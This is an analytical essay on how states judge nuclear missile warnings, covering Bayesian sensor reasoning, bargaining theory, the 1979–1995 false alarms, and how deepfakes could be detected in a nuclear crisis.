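Barrett and colleagues assume that operators take about three and a half minutes on average to resolve an alarm from one sensor system, and that these times follow an exponential distribution. The share of alarms still unresolved after *w* minutes is then e^(−*w*/3.5). For an apparent attack by land-based missiles, they put the most likely decision time under launch on warning at 16 minutes in Russia and about 20 in the United States. That leaves about 1 alarm in 100 unresolved in Russia and 1 in 325 in the United States. For missiles from a nearby submarine, Russian leaders have effectively no time and American leaders about three minutes, so all alarms would remain unresolved in Russia and about 40 percent in the United States. These decision times come from *Accidental Nuclear War* by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), so they predate Russia's present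 satellites.

Even a well-equipped state may give up part of its advantage in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries require two kinds of sensor to agree when relations are calm but accept one when they are tense. They quote Blair's finding that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive reports from any two justified high confidence in an attack. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a single false alarm from satellites or radars could be enough to justify that confidence. Because NORAD worried about sabotage, it was also prepared to count an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as evidence of attack.

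The premise is weaker for India and Pakistan, because a state with no warning satellites cannot receive a false alarm from one, and a state that plans to retaliate only after an attack does not need to check a missile warning within minutes. But such a state still receives alarming reports from radars, informants, foreign broadcasters and social media, and many of those are easier to fake than a satellite's infrared signal. Ford, writing for the Hudson Institute, suggests that governments should argue less about alert levels and more about how to maximize their leaders' decision time, but extra time helps a state only if it can use it to check the report.

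### What one alarm proves

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose that during a crisis a government puts the chance of an attack at 1 percent. Its warning sensor detects 95 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time when there is no attack. In 10,000 such situations, there would be 100 attacks. The sensor would detect 95 of them and give 99 false alarms in the other 9,900 situations. So 95 of the 194 alarms would be real, and the probability of an attack given one alarm is 49 percent.

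A second sensor of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first one's, would lower the probability of an attack to 4.6 percent if it detected nothing and raise it to 99 percent if it also gave an alarm. A government with only one sensor has to stay at 49 percent. It must also avoid treating the lack of a second sensor as evidence that there is no attack, because detecting nothing is evidence only when a working sensor could have detected the attack.

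A single alarm is much more persuasive in a tenser crisis. If the starting chance of attack is 5 percent, one alarm raises it to 83 percent. A silent second sensor would bring that down to 20 percent. Two governments with the same fears and the same first alarm can therefore reach very different estimates without either making a mistake, if only one of them has a second sensor.

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of American warning systems, points out that there may be little evidence from which to estimate these probabilities. If a government puts the chance of attack at 1 percent before an alarm, the alarm raises it to 16 percent with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, but to 91 percent with a rate of 0.1 percent. A government learns which rate is right by operating the sensor for years, so a new sensor is less useful than an identical one with a long record.

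Sensors may also fail to be independent. *Is There a Ghost in the Machine?* (2018) summarizes a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later the US defense secretary, who thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports together unless they shared a way of failing. If a shared fault made the second sensor repeat a fifth of the first one's false alarms, two alarms would mean an 82 percent chance of attack instead of 99 percent, and a government unaware of the fault would be far too confident.

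### When acting looks better than waiting

Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way, *B* the loss that a government averts by acting on a real attack, and *C* the cost of acting on a false one. Acting gains *B* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it beats waiting when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranged, the rule is to act if

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If *B* and *C* are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. A single alarm raises the chance to just below this threshold if the starting chance is 1 percent, and well above it if the starting chance is 5 percent. In the 5 percent case, a government whose other sensor detected nothing would put the chance at 20 percent and wait.

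A critic can reply that *B* and *C* are far from equal when acting means launching nuclear weapons. A launch only saves missiles that the incoming warheads would have destroyed, and a state with submarines at sea can retaliate without them. Carter judged that enough of the American command system would survive an enemy attack to order a massive, if delayed, response. If starting a war by mistake is 99 times as bad as losing the missiles in their silos, the threshold for launching is 99 percent, and even two agreeing alarms do not quite raise a starting chance of 1 percent to that level. On these numbers, a sensible American president would almost never launch on warning.

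The premise is more plausible for states with small or vulnerable arsenals, because an attack might leave them unable to retaliate. Narang and Sagan worry about "use them or lose them" fears in such states. They cite China and North Korea facing the United States, and Pakistan facing India, as cases where a government may doubt that its forces would survive. The superpowers have also been susceptible to this reasoning. Davis (2020) reconstructs how an adviser might urge a president in a desperate crisis to strike first, in the hope of paralyzing the enemy's command system while destroying most of its weapons. He notes that Soviet leaders thought an attack out of the blue unlikely but were prepared to pre-empt one that looked imminent.

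Escalation also includes steps far short of a launch, such as dispersing mobile missiles. Dispersal does little harm if the alarm is false and could save the missiles if it is real. If *C* is a nineteenth of *B*, the threshold for dispersing is 5 percent. With a starting chance of 1 percent, a government with one alarm and no second sensor puts the chance of an attack at 49 percent and disperses its launchers, while a government whose second sensor detected nothing puts it at 4.6 percent and leaves them in place. This is a more realistic route from a false alarm to a worse crisis than an immediate launch, and it does not require anyone to be reckless.

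The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* deals with the more general problem of an analyst who can alert a leader at once or wait for more information. Waiting helps only if better information is coming, and a state without a second source may not get any.

### Why the rival's denial changes nothing

The stronger government often knows that the alarm is false, most obviously when it is the supposed attacker and has launched nothing. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives the classic account of why telling the other government this may achieve nothing.

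In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war at a cost of $20 to each side, with an even chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. If each is certain that it would win, each values war at $80 and no division satisfies both. Differences of information can cause such optimism, but Fearon argues that they can't be the whole explanation, because both sides would gain by sharing what they know and finding a deal. He thinks they don't because each has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows. A state that would back down wants to look as determined as one that would fight, so a rival learns nothing from a statement that either could make just as easily.

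A denial of attack has the same defect. A government that has launched nothing and one that has launched and wants its victim to hold fire would both deny an attack, so the denial leaves the weaker side's estimate at 49 percent. The situation is less hostile than bargaining over territory, because an innocent government wants to avoid an accidental war and has no reason to lie, but the weaker side doesn't know that it is dealing with an innocent government.

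Fearon's account of July 1914 includes a true warning that failed for this reason. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor avoided asking directly what Britain would do, since the question might have revealed how far Germany was backing Austria. A government with poor warning systems may be just as reluctant to ask a rival whether an alarm is real, because the question would reveal that it cannot tell.

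States can make their statements more credible by backing them with costly actions, such as mobilizing troops or staking their leaders' reputations. Fearon points out that such signals can increase the risk of war, since their costs often come from real military danger. Powell (2006) describes the choice of what to offer a rival as a trade-off between risk and return, because the rival is more likely to accept a larger offer but the state keeps less. A government that can't judge its rival's resolve knows less about which offers the rival would accept.

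Of the historical cases in Fearon's article, the Russo-Japanese War is the closest to verification asymmetry. Japan's far superior intelligence service had given its army a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians because they had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. It attacked in February 1904. The case supports the claim that the better-informed side cannot pass on what it knows, but it complicates the view that the side with weaker intelligence is the dangerous one, since the better-informed state started the war. The private information also concerned military strength rather than whether a missile was in the air.

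First-strike advantages make these failures more dangerous. In the $100 example, if the side that attacks first wins 60 percent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $40 to either side, and the range of divisions that deter both from attacking shrinks from $30–70 to $40–60. At 70 percent only an even split deters both, and above that no division does. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves. Even in 1914, when leaders held extreme views about the benefits of striking first, those benefits became a concern only late in the crisis. He thinks they aggravate other causes of war by leaving less room for a settlement. An alarm that one side cannot resolve could plausibly be one of those causes.

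### Estimates of war by mistake

Several analysts have estimated the danger from false alarms. Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure, which engineers also use for nuclear power plants. It has three sources of false alarm: alarms that two kinds of sensor appear to confirm, single-sensor alarms that operators fail to resolve during a crisis, and terrorist nuclear attacks that resemble an attack by the rival. For each source, they multiply its frequency by the probability of each other condition needed for a launch, then add the results. Their mean estimate is a 2 percent chance of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia each year, or 1 percent if leaders would believe an alarm only in a crisis. The medians are 0.9 and 0.3 percent, and the 90 percent interval in the main case runs from 0.02 to 7 percent.

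Barrett and colleagues assume roughly one crisis every few decades, lasting 13 to 30 days, or about 14 hours a year on average. Crises account for about half of the estimated risk, so in their model an hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. This fits the Bayesian example, in which the same alarm is far more convincing when the starting chance of attack is higher.

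The weakest input is the probability that a leader would launch. No president has faced a full missile-attack warning during a superpower crisis, so Barrett and colleagues treat every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which averages one half. For calm periods they have one case, a Russian alarm in 1995 that did not lead to a launch, and their formula gives an average of one third. If leaders are a tenth as likely to launch as these averages imply, the estimated risk falls about tenfold. Both averages are probably much too high, since they mostly reflect a lack of evidence.

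Other estimates are similar in size, though they measure different things. Wallace and colleagues calculated that under launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 percent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack, but they did not estimate how often crises happen. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2013) puts the expected probability of nuclear war over the 66 years from 1945 above 50 percent, or about 1 percent a year. That figure includes crises that lead directly to nuclear war and conventional wars that grow into one, as well as accidents and misperceptions, so its closeness to Barrett and colleagues' figure is partly a coincidence. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett 2018) covers still more routes to nuclear war and draws on 60 historical incidents.

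None of these studies set out to test inequality. Barrett and colleagues treat Russian and American warning systems as functionally equivalent, apart from the unequal decision times, but one of their results comes close to a test. If one country credibly kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, the other would have more time to resolve an alarm. The median annual risk falls from 0.9 percent to 0.5 percent if one country does this and to 0.3 percent if both do. The unequal case is, if anything, slightly safer than the average of the two equal ones, which is 0.6 percent, but the figures are rounded and the difference may mean nothing. More importantly, neither side in the model reacts to what the other does, so the model could not have shown any danger that comes from their interaction.

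### Three pairs of rivals

Comparing two strong rivals, two weak rivals, and a mixed pair isolates the effect of inequality. If inequality adds nothing, the result for the mixed pair should fall halfway between those for the equal pairs. The numbers in the table are invented but consistent. A strong state has the two independent sensors described above, and a weak state has one. Each state starts with an estimated 5 percent chance of attack and strikes if its estimate passes 50 percent. The middle column assumes that a forger tries once, against whichever side is easier to fool, and succeeds half the time against a weak state and 5 percent of the time against a strong one. In the last column, a state that cannot tell that an alarm is false disperses its launchers. A strong rival notices this 90 percent of the time and a weak rival 30 percent.

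| Pair | One side strikes after a random false alarm | A forger deceives one side | One side notices launchers that the other dispersed after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 0.02% | 5% | 0.02% |
| One of each | 1.0% | 50% | 0.9% |
| Both weak | 2.0% | 50% | 0.6% |

If false alarms are random, a pair of states with unequal ability to verify intelligence is exactly midway in danger between two strong verifiers and two weak ones, because the strong side's sensors don't affect the weak side's errors. Two weak verifiers are the most dangerous pair, which is a serious problem for the argument that unequal capacity makes crises unstable.

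Real pairs of states are harder to compare, because states with poor verification often have small arsenals as well. The United States and North Korea are very unequal in both respects. A North Korean leader who expects an American strike to destroy the country's whole arsenal has a large *B* and a low threshold for acting. The same leader, with the same single sensor, might wait if the rival were too weak to carry out such a strike. A crisis between the United States and North Korea could therefore be more dangerous than one between two weak states even if unequal verification played no part. The two kinds of inequality overlap, since a satellite that can check a photograph of a missile launcher can also help to target the launcher.

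Inequality matters more clearly when intelligence is forged, because a forger can target the state less able to verify it, whereas malfunctions strike at random. The mixed pair is then as dangerous as the pair of weak states, and further improvements on the strong side make neither state safer. The forger need not be one of the rivals. Barrett and colleagues observe that a third party could raise tensions between the United States and Russia and make either more likely to misread events, although their model assumes that terrorists do not time their attacks to coincide with a crisis. However, a weak government that knows it can't check anything may distrust every alarming report, and so be harder to fool than the table suggests.

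That distrust would also extend to genuine reassurance. If the weaker side suspects that the stronger could fabricate convincing sensor data, an offer of data may increase its fear of attack. For example, the weaker side might believe that a rival planning an attack would send reassuring data 90 percent of the time, while an innocent rival would do so only 60 percent of the time, because it might not know that there was an alarm to explain. Receiving the data would then raise the weaker side's estimate of the chance of attack from 49 to 59 percent. This problem arises only between unequal states, because two strong states would not need each other's data and two weak ones would have little to offer.

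Conventional war can widen the gap in states' ability to verify intelligence. Some warning satellites and command systems serve both nuclear and non-nuclear forces, and Acton (2018) finds that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on such systems in a conventional war. An attack meant to win the conventional fight could look like preparation for a nuclear strike, which *Escalation through Entanglement* calls "misinterpreted warning". The attack would also destroy sensors the victim needs to tell whether a nuclear strike is coming. According to a study of Russian forces that Barrett and colleagues quote, Russian doctrine allows leaders to consider a first strike if an enemy attacks key parts of the early-warning system.

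The stronger side can also misread alerts, and this is the only column in which the mixed pair is the worst. When a weak state disperses its launchers after a false alarm, a strong rival is likely to notice. The rival knows that it has launched nothing, so the dispersal looks like unprovoked preparation for an attack. Two weak states produce about twice as many such alerts but notice a smaller share of them, while two strong states clear nearly all their false alarms before dispersing anything. If we ignore the strong state's rare errors, the mixed pair is worse than two weak states whenever a strong state is more than twice as likely as a weak one to notice a dispersal.

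A strong state that notices an alert will not necessarily misread it. It may have watched its rival disperse launchers in earlier crises, or intercepted the messages about the false alarm. If so, its intelligence capacity would relieve much of the fear that detecting the alert creates.

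## False missile warnings and how they were cleared

Four false alarms are the best evidence on whether a well-equipped government can clear a warning that a poorly equipped one cannot. Two happened in the United States, in November 1979 and June 1980, one in the Soviet Union in September 1983, and one in Russia in January 1995. None led to a nuclear launch. Popular accounts get some of the facts wrong, including which checks officers could make and who made the decision.

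American officers dealt with doubtful signals every day. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports 1,544 routine conference calls in 1979 and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms in the eighteen months to June 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nobody had yet convened a missile attack conference, the next level, which would bring in the president.

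### The test scenario of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false because the screens were displaying a scenario written to test the warning computers.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) is a memo with an attached explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Satellites and radars sent some of their data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Within sixty seconds, officers in both places noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars had detected none and the infrared satellites had detected no launches, though both systems were working.

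The Pentagon's duty director called a threat assessment conference. By Brown's account, its participants judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data lasted three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. The times may differ only because the accounts use different start and end points. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Brown stressed that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated.

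Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the test software moved onto the live display for reasons nobody could explain. The U.S. Space Force says a scheduled test was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. After a four-month investigation, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of funds.

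Brown told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) recounts two more cases within four months in which test data was mistaken for real data. On March 5 a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real. On March 6 an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, set a switch to the wrong position. Staff caught the second error at once because the testers had briefed everyone 72 hours ahead and kept a telephone line open. No forces reacted either time.

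### The failed chip of June 1980

A design choice partly caused the 1980 alarms. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. They had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When a chip in the communications equipment failed, it replaced some zeros with 2s at random. On May 28, SAC's display briefly showed 2,020 missiles. NORAD began looking for the fault, but nobody called a conference.

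At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. The duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines, because standing instructions required this on any indication of attack. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles about six minutes after the first reading. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles.

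For submarine missiles, SAC could compare NORAD's report with data that came directly from the sensors. Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, sent the Pentagon a fact sheet stressing that these direct connections showed no hostile activity. SAC had no direct connection to the radars that would track land-based missiles, so its staff had to ask NORAD about the 2,020. NORAD could report what its sensors had detected, but it could not see the message its own equipment was sending. Engineers later gave NORAD a display of its outgoing messages, and SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

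Hart and Goldwater found that every command post recognized the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Yet the alarm took 32 minutes to end, about as long as a missile from Russia would have taken to arrive. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no attack. But the conference had its own checklist, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

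Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning recurred. SAC again ordered crews to start their engines. NORAD rejected the warning in under four minutes, but SAC kept its alert going for about 17 minutes.

Accounts of the cause differ. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again under test, but Hart and Goldwater wrote that NORAD had reproduced the error on June 6. The National Security Archive suggests that later attempts may have failed. Even if the 46-cent chip was faulty, that would not fully explain the false warning, because the message format let one wrong digit look like an attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, also found poor management and computers unsuited to the job.

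The best-known story about 1979 probably comes from the June alarm. In his memoir, Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates did not date the call. Most retellings place it in November 1979, including UPI (2019), which describes analysts watching their monitors at 3 a.m. But the November alarm came on a Friday, shortly before nine in the morning in Colorado. The June 3 alarm matches the hour in Gates's account and showed similar numbers, and Odom wrote that day that he had monitored the conference call the night before.

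These alarms also worried Moscow. After newspapers reported the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*. In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw American forces going on alert might alert their own and start a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

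### Five missiles from Montana

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a satellite system that the Soviet military had put into service that year reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, conclude that the likely cause was sunlight reflected off high clouds. The satellite Cosmos 1382, almost 32,000 kilometers up, was viewing the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana along the edge of the Earth. Near the equinox, the sun lined up with the satellite and the base, so the clouds could have reflected enough sunlight to resemble rocket exhaust. This explanation is a reconstruction, but a persuasive one, since the Soviet Union soon added a satellite that watched the same fields from another angle.

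Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that had to validate these alarms. Physics Today lists among his reasons for rejecting the alarm that the other sensors, ground radars, had detected nothing. But the radars would have detected the missiles only about fifteen minutes before impact, so the lack of a detection meant little until then. He also had reasons to doubt the alarm before that point, because he distrusted the new satellites and thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

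Petrov's reasoning could partly substitute for a second sensor. A government might put the chance of attack at 5 percent before an alarm and 83 percent after it. If one real attack in fifty would begin with as few as five missiles, and almost every false alarm from this cause would look that small, learning that the alarm showed only five would lower the estimate to about 9 percent. But this reasoning works only when an error looks unlike an attack. The scenario on NORAD's screens in 1979 was a full-scale raid, so an officer reasoning as Petrov did would have had more cause to believe it. American officers could reject it because their sensors detected nothing.

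Specialists on Soviet forces doubt the popular story that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. They also doubt Chatham House's judgment that the alarm could easily have led to retaliation. The computer automatically sent alarms up the chain of command, which had at least three levels above the satellite center. Forden and colleagues think the General Staff may have been calling Petrov for information. Soviet planners had also built their forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would probably have issued a preliminary command that prepared the missiles to fire, then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching.

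The specialists have the better case, because the popular version assumes that Soviet procedures copied American ones. Still, a preliminary command in the autumn of 1983, weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, would have been a serious step. Petrov could not know what his superiors would do if he confirmed the warning, and he told them it was false. By his account, the investigators then tried to make him the scapegoat for a flawed system that had been rushed into service.

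### The Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. Its altitude and range resembled those of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Governments have since tried to make launch notices more reliable.

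A duty general received the report on a Krokus terminal and decided to pass it to the top of the government. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Strategic Command and Control* suggests one reason was fear that a single missile could explode high over Russia and disable its electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The alert activated the portable terminals, or nuclear briefcases, of President Boris Yeltsin, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. Russia's satellites watched American missile fields and not the Norwegian Sea, so Russia could not use them to check the radar report. The radar crew had to keep tracking the rocket for a few minutes until its path showed that it was not heading toward Russia.

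A former CIA official called the Norwegian rocket alert the most dangerous moment of the missile age, and Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* describes it as a narrow escape from nuclear war. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) gives a more skeptical account. A former Russian diplomat confirms that the alert reached Yeltsin's briefcase, but says officials in Moscow quickly recognized the mistake and stood down. Activating the briefcases let leaders confer and was not an order to prepare a launch. The alarm still went further than the other three, since neither American alarm led to a conference with the president.

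### What each side could check

| Alarm | Independent check available at once | Time taken to reject the warning | Flight time if the attack had been real |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Satellites and radars, both working and showing nothing | Under 6 to 8 minutes | About 15 minutes for nearby submarine missiles |
| June 3, 1980 | Direct sensor data for submarine missiles, a telephone call for the rest | A few minutes, but 32 to end the alert | About 15 minutes for nearby submarine missiles |
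| September 1983 | None until radars could see over the horizon | No official timing published | About 30 minutes |
| January 1995 | None from satellites | A few minutes | Just over 10 minutes from the Norwegian Sea |

The table compares different kinds of fault, so it is weaker evidence than it may appear that verification capacity decides how fast an alarm ends. The American alarms began in computers that processed or passed on sensor data, so checking the sensors directly could disprove them. In 1983 and 1995 the sensors had detected something real, and the difficulty was identifying it.

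The Norwegian rocket is more fairly compared with a less famous American alarm. At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon told Odom that one of three West Coast radars had detected a submarine-launched missile "with high confidence", due to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom wrote that the duty officer should have used a more urgent type of call that would have included Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. In both cases one radar misidentified a harmless object as a submarine-launched missile. But the Americans also had satellites that monitored the oceans, so they could check whether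 any other sensor had detected a launch.

Officers with several sensors can also check whether reports arrive in the expected order, which a government with only one working sensor cannot do. In June 1978, a radar in North Dakota that detects missiles near the end of their flight reported a threat. Every earlier sensor should have reported it first, so Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, considered an attack very unlikely from the start. NORAD traced the alarm to a computer error in seven minutes.

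Russia's early-warning system weakened after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, which left several of its radars in foreign countries. Latvia had the station at Skrunda closed in 1998, leaving a gap in coverage to the northwest until Russia began operating a radar in Belarus in the early 2000s. Russia's early-warning satellites also wore out faster than it replaced them. For most of 2015 it had none working, until it launched the first of the Tundra series that November.

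Soviet warning satellites left gaps even when they worked. American warning satellites look down on whole oceans and continents, while the Soviet design looked sideways at the American missile fields so that a rocket would stand out against dark space. According to Shipler (2022), the Soviet-designed satellites cover only a sliver of North America, detect a missile only once it has climbed to where its plume is dimmer, and can produce false detections from glow in the atmosphere. If they miss a launch, radar gives Russian leaders just over 10 minutes' warning of a missile from a submarine near Norway and about 17 minutes for one from Wyoming. These gaps were one reason for later proposals to share warning data.

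Russia learned from its mistakes. Forden and colleagues credit its engineers with changing hardware and software to filter out reflections like those of 1983, and with gathering more than fifteen years of data on natural phenomena that can look like a launch.

### Luck or safeguards

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the false data and prevented any irreversible step. Brown had called the warning system "fundamentally sound" after the 1979 alarm. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy, a defense consultant who supports land-based missiles, uses the senators' findings against critics who say such missiles are on a hair trigger. GAO, the government's auditor, was less reassured, and told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

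In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan interprets the same events as organizational failures. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he thinks officials blamed cheap chips and individual errors because that spared them from asking whether the command system was badly designed. He also asks what would have happened if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political confrontation. A coincidence with a missile test was plausible. On the night of March 14, 1980, less than twelve weeks before the chip failed, Soviet submarines fired missiles in a training exercise. Their projected track included Oregon, and American officers took five minutes to establish that they would land in Kamchatka.

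Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, puts more weight on luck, meaning outcomes that no one's control can explain. He argues that after surviving a nuclear crisis, governments and scholars tend to credit good management. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had a similar worry in 1979, writing that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

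The disagreement over safeguards and luck depends largely on how many barriers were left when each alarm ended. In 1979 and 1980 several remained, since nobody had called the president and the sensors showed no missiles. In 1983 Petrov's superiors and the Soviet practice of waiting for explosions could still have prevented a launch. In 1995 the warning had already reached the Russian president, and the remaining barriers were his judgment and a few minutes of radar tracking. But relations between Washington and Moscow were better than they had been for most of the Cold War, which made an attack hard to believe and partly made up for the missing satellite data. The timing was accidental, so in that sense luck played a part. The American alarms are better evidence for safeguards, though they also came when no confrontation was under way.

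Safeguards against false alarms can also lead officers to dismiss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion after officers had decided that the June data were false, and wondered whether those officers could have recognized a real attack that began with stray data. An enemy who knew this might try to send false warnings before a real attack.

The safe endings of past false alarms are weak evidence about the danger of future ones, because an alarm that led to nuclear war might have left no archives and nobody to read them. If each of the four alarms had a 20 percent chance of causing a war, there would still be a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) that all four ended well. And if only the survivors of good outcomes can study the record, they will find four good outcomes whether the chance was 20 percent or 1 percent. The details of each case are more informative than the count, since they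 show which check stopped the alarm and what would have come next.

Secrecy again limits the public record. Newspapers reported the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 within days, but the alarm of May 28, 1980 became public only in 2012. Odom called the June 1978 conference the third, and Hart and Goldwater list four more up to June 1980, which makes at least seven. The Cold War figures that Hayes cites include only six. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages sent by its own computers, but its spokesmen guessed that this happened two or three times a year.

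Other governments have disclosed much less than the United States. Soviet operators apparently also had a training-tape accident in the 1970s, but little is known about it. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea have published nothing comparable to the American files.

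## Fabricated images and recordings in nuclear crises

The false alarms of 1979 to 1995 came from machines, without any attempt at deception. A forger can choose to show a government something it already fears. One way is to use a deepfake, a video, image or recording that AI has generated or altered to show something that did not happen. Generative AI lets forgers make these with little time and equipment. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) produced fake videos of public speakers, and one freely available model needed about three minutes on a single graphics processor to make a five-second clip. A deepfake becomes dangerous in a nuclear crisis if it reaches a leader before anyone exposes it and changes what the leader does.

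### Testing a suspect file

An analyst checking a suspect video first looks for an earlier copy. Much misleading war footage is old or comes from another country, and searching the web for a few still frames can turn up the original in minutes. If nothing turns up, the analyst examines the file. The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, so each camera leaves its own faint noise pattern in everything it records. If the pattern is missing around a face, someone has probably replaced the face. But social networks compress videos on upload and usually remove the record of when and with what camera they were made. This destroys much of the evidence, so a government with the original file can learn far more than one with only the online copy.

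Voice recordings offer less to examine, but one clue is the hum of the electricity supply, which a microphone near mains wiring may pick up. The supply in India and Pakistan alternates about 50 times a second, and the exact rate drifts slightly with demand, in the same way across a whole grid. An analyst can compare the hum with a log of the grid's frequency to find out when the recording was made, and a sudden jump in the hum suggests a cut. To test a recording of a Pakistani general, an Indian analyst would need a log of Pakistan's grid that someone started keeping before the crisis. Even then, a genuine recording made outdoors on a battery-powered phone may contain no hum, and a careful forger could add one.

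The best way to check a satellite image, a photograph of dispersed launchers, or a video of a missile brigade leaving its garrison is to compare it with separate satellite imagery. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* argues that optical and radar satellites can help outsiders verify the nuclear threats Russia has made since invading Ukraine in 2022.

A provenance record lets an honest source prove that a file is genuine. The camera computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and editing software can add a signed entry for each change. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Social media platforms have hardly adopted it, according to *AI misinformation is threatening emergency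 communications* (Beaty, 2025).

A valid provenance record shows which key signed a file and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the camera was pointed at a real event, because a forger can photograph a fake image on a screen. A missing record is weak evidence of forgery while most genuine files lack one. Rivals would also have to trust whoever controls the keys, and Pakistan would be unlikely to accept an Indian army camera's signature as proof of what the Indian army had done.

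### How well detectors work

Trained detectors are programs that learn to tell real files from fake ones from thousands of labeled examples. They answer in seconds, which makes them attractive in a crisis. Good detectors score about 99 percent on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces that researchers often use for training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* that accuracy falls to 68.2 percent on real-world deepfakes. They say this is because most training collections use forgery methods more than three years old, and because subtitles, stickers and beauty filters on social media clips cover up the traces detectors look for.

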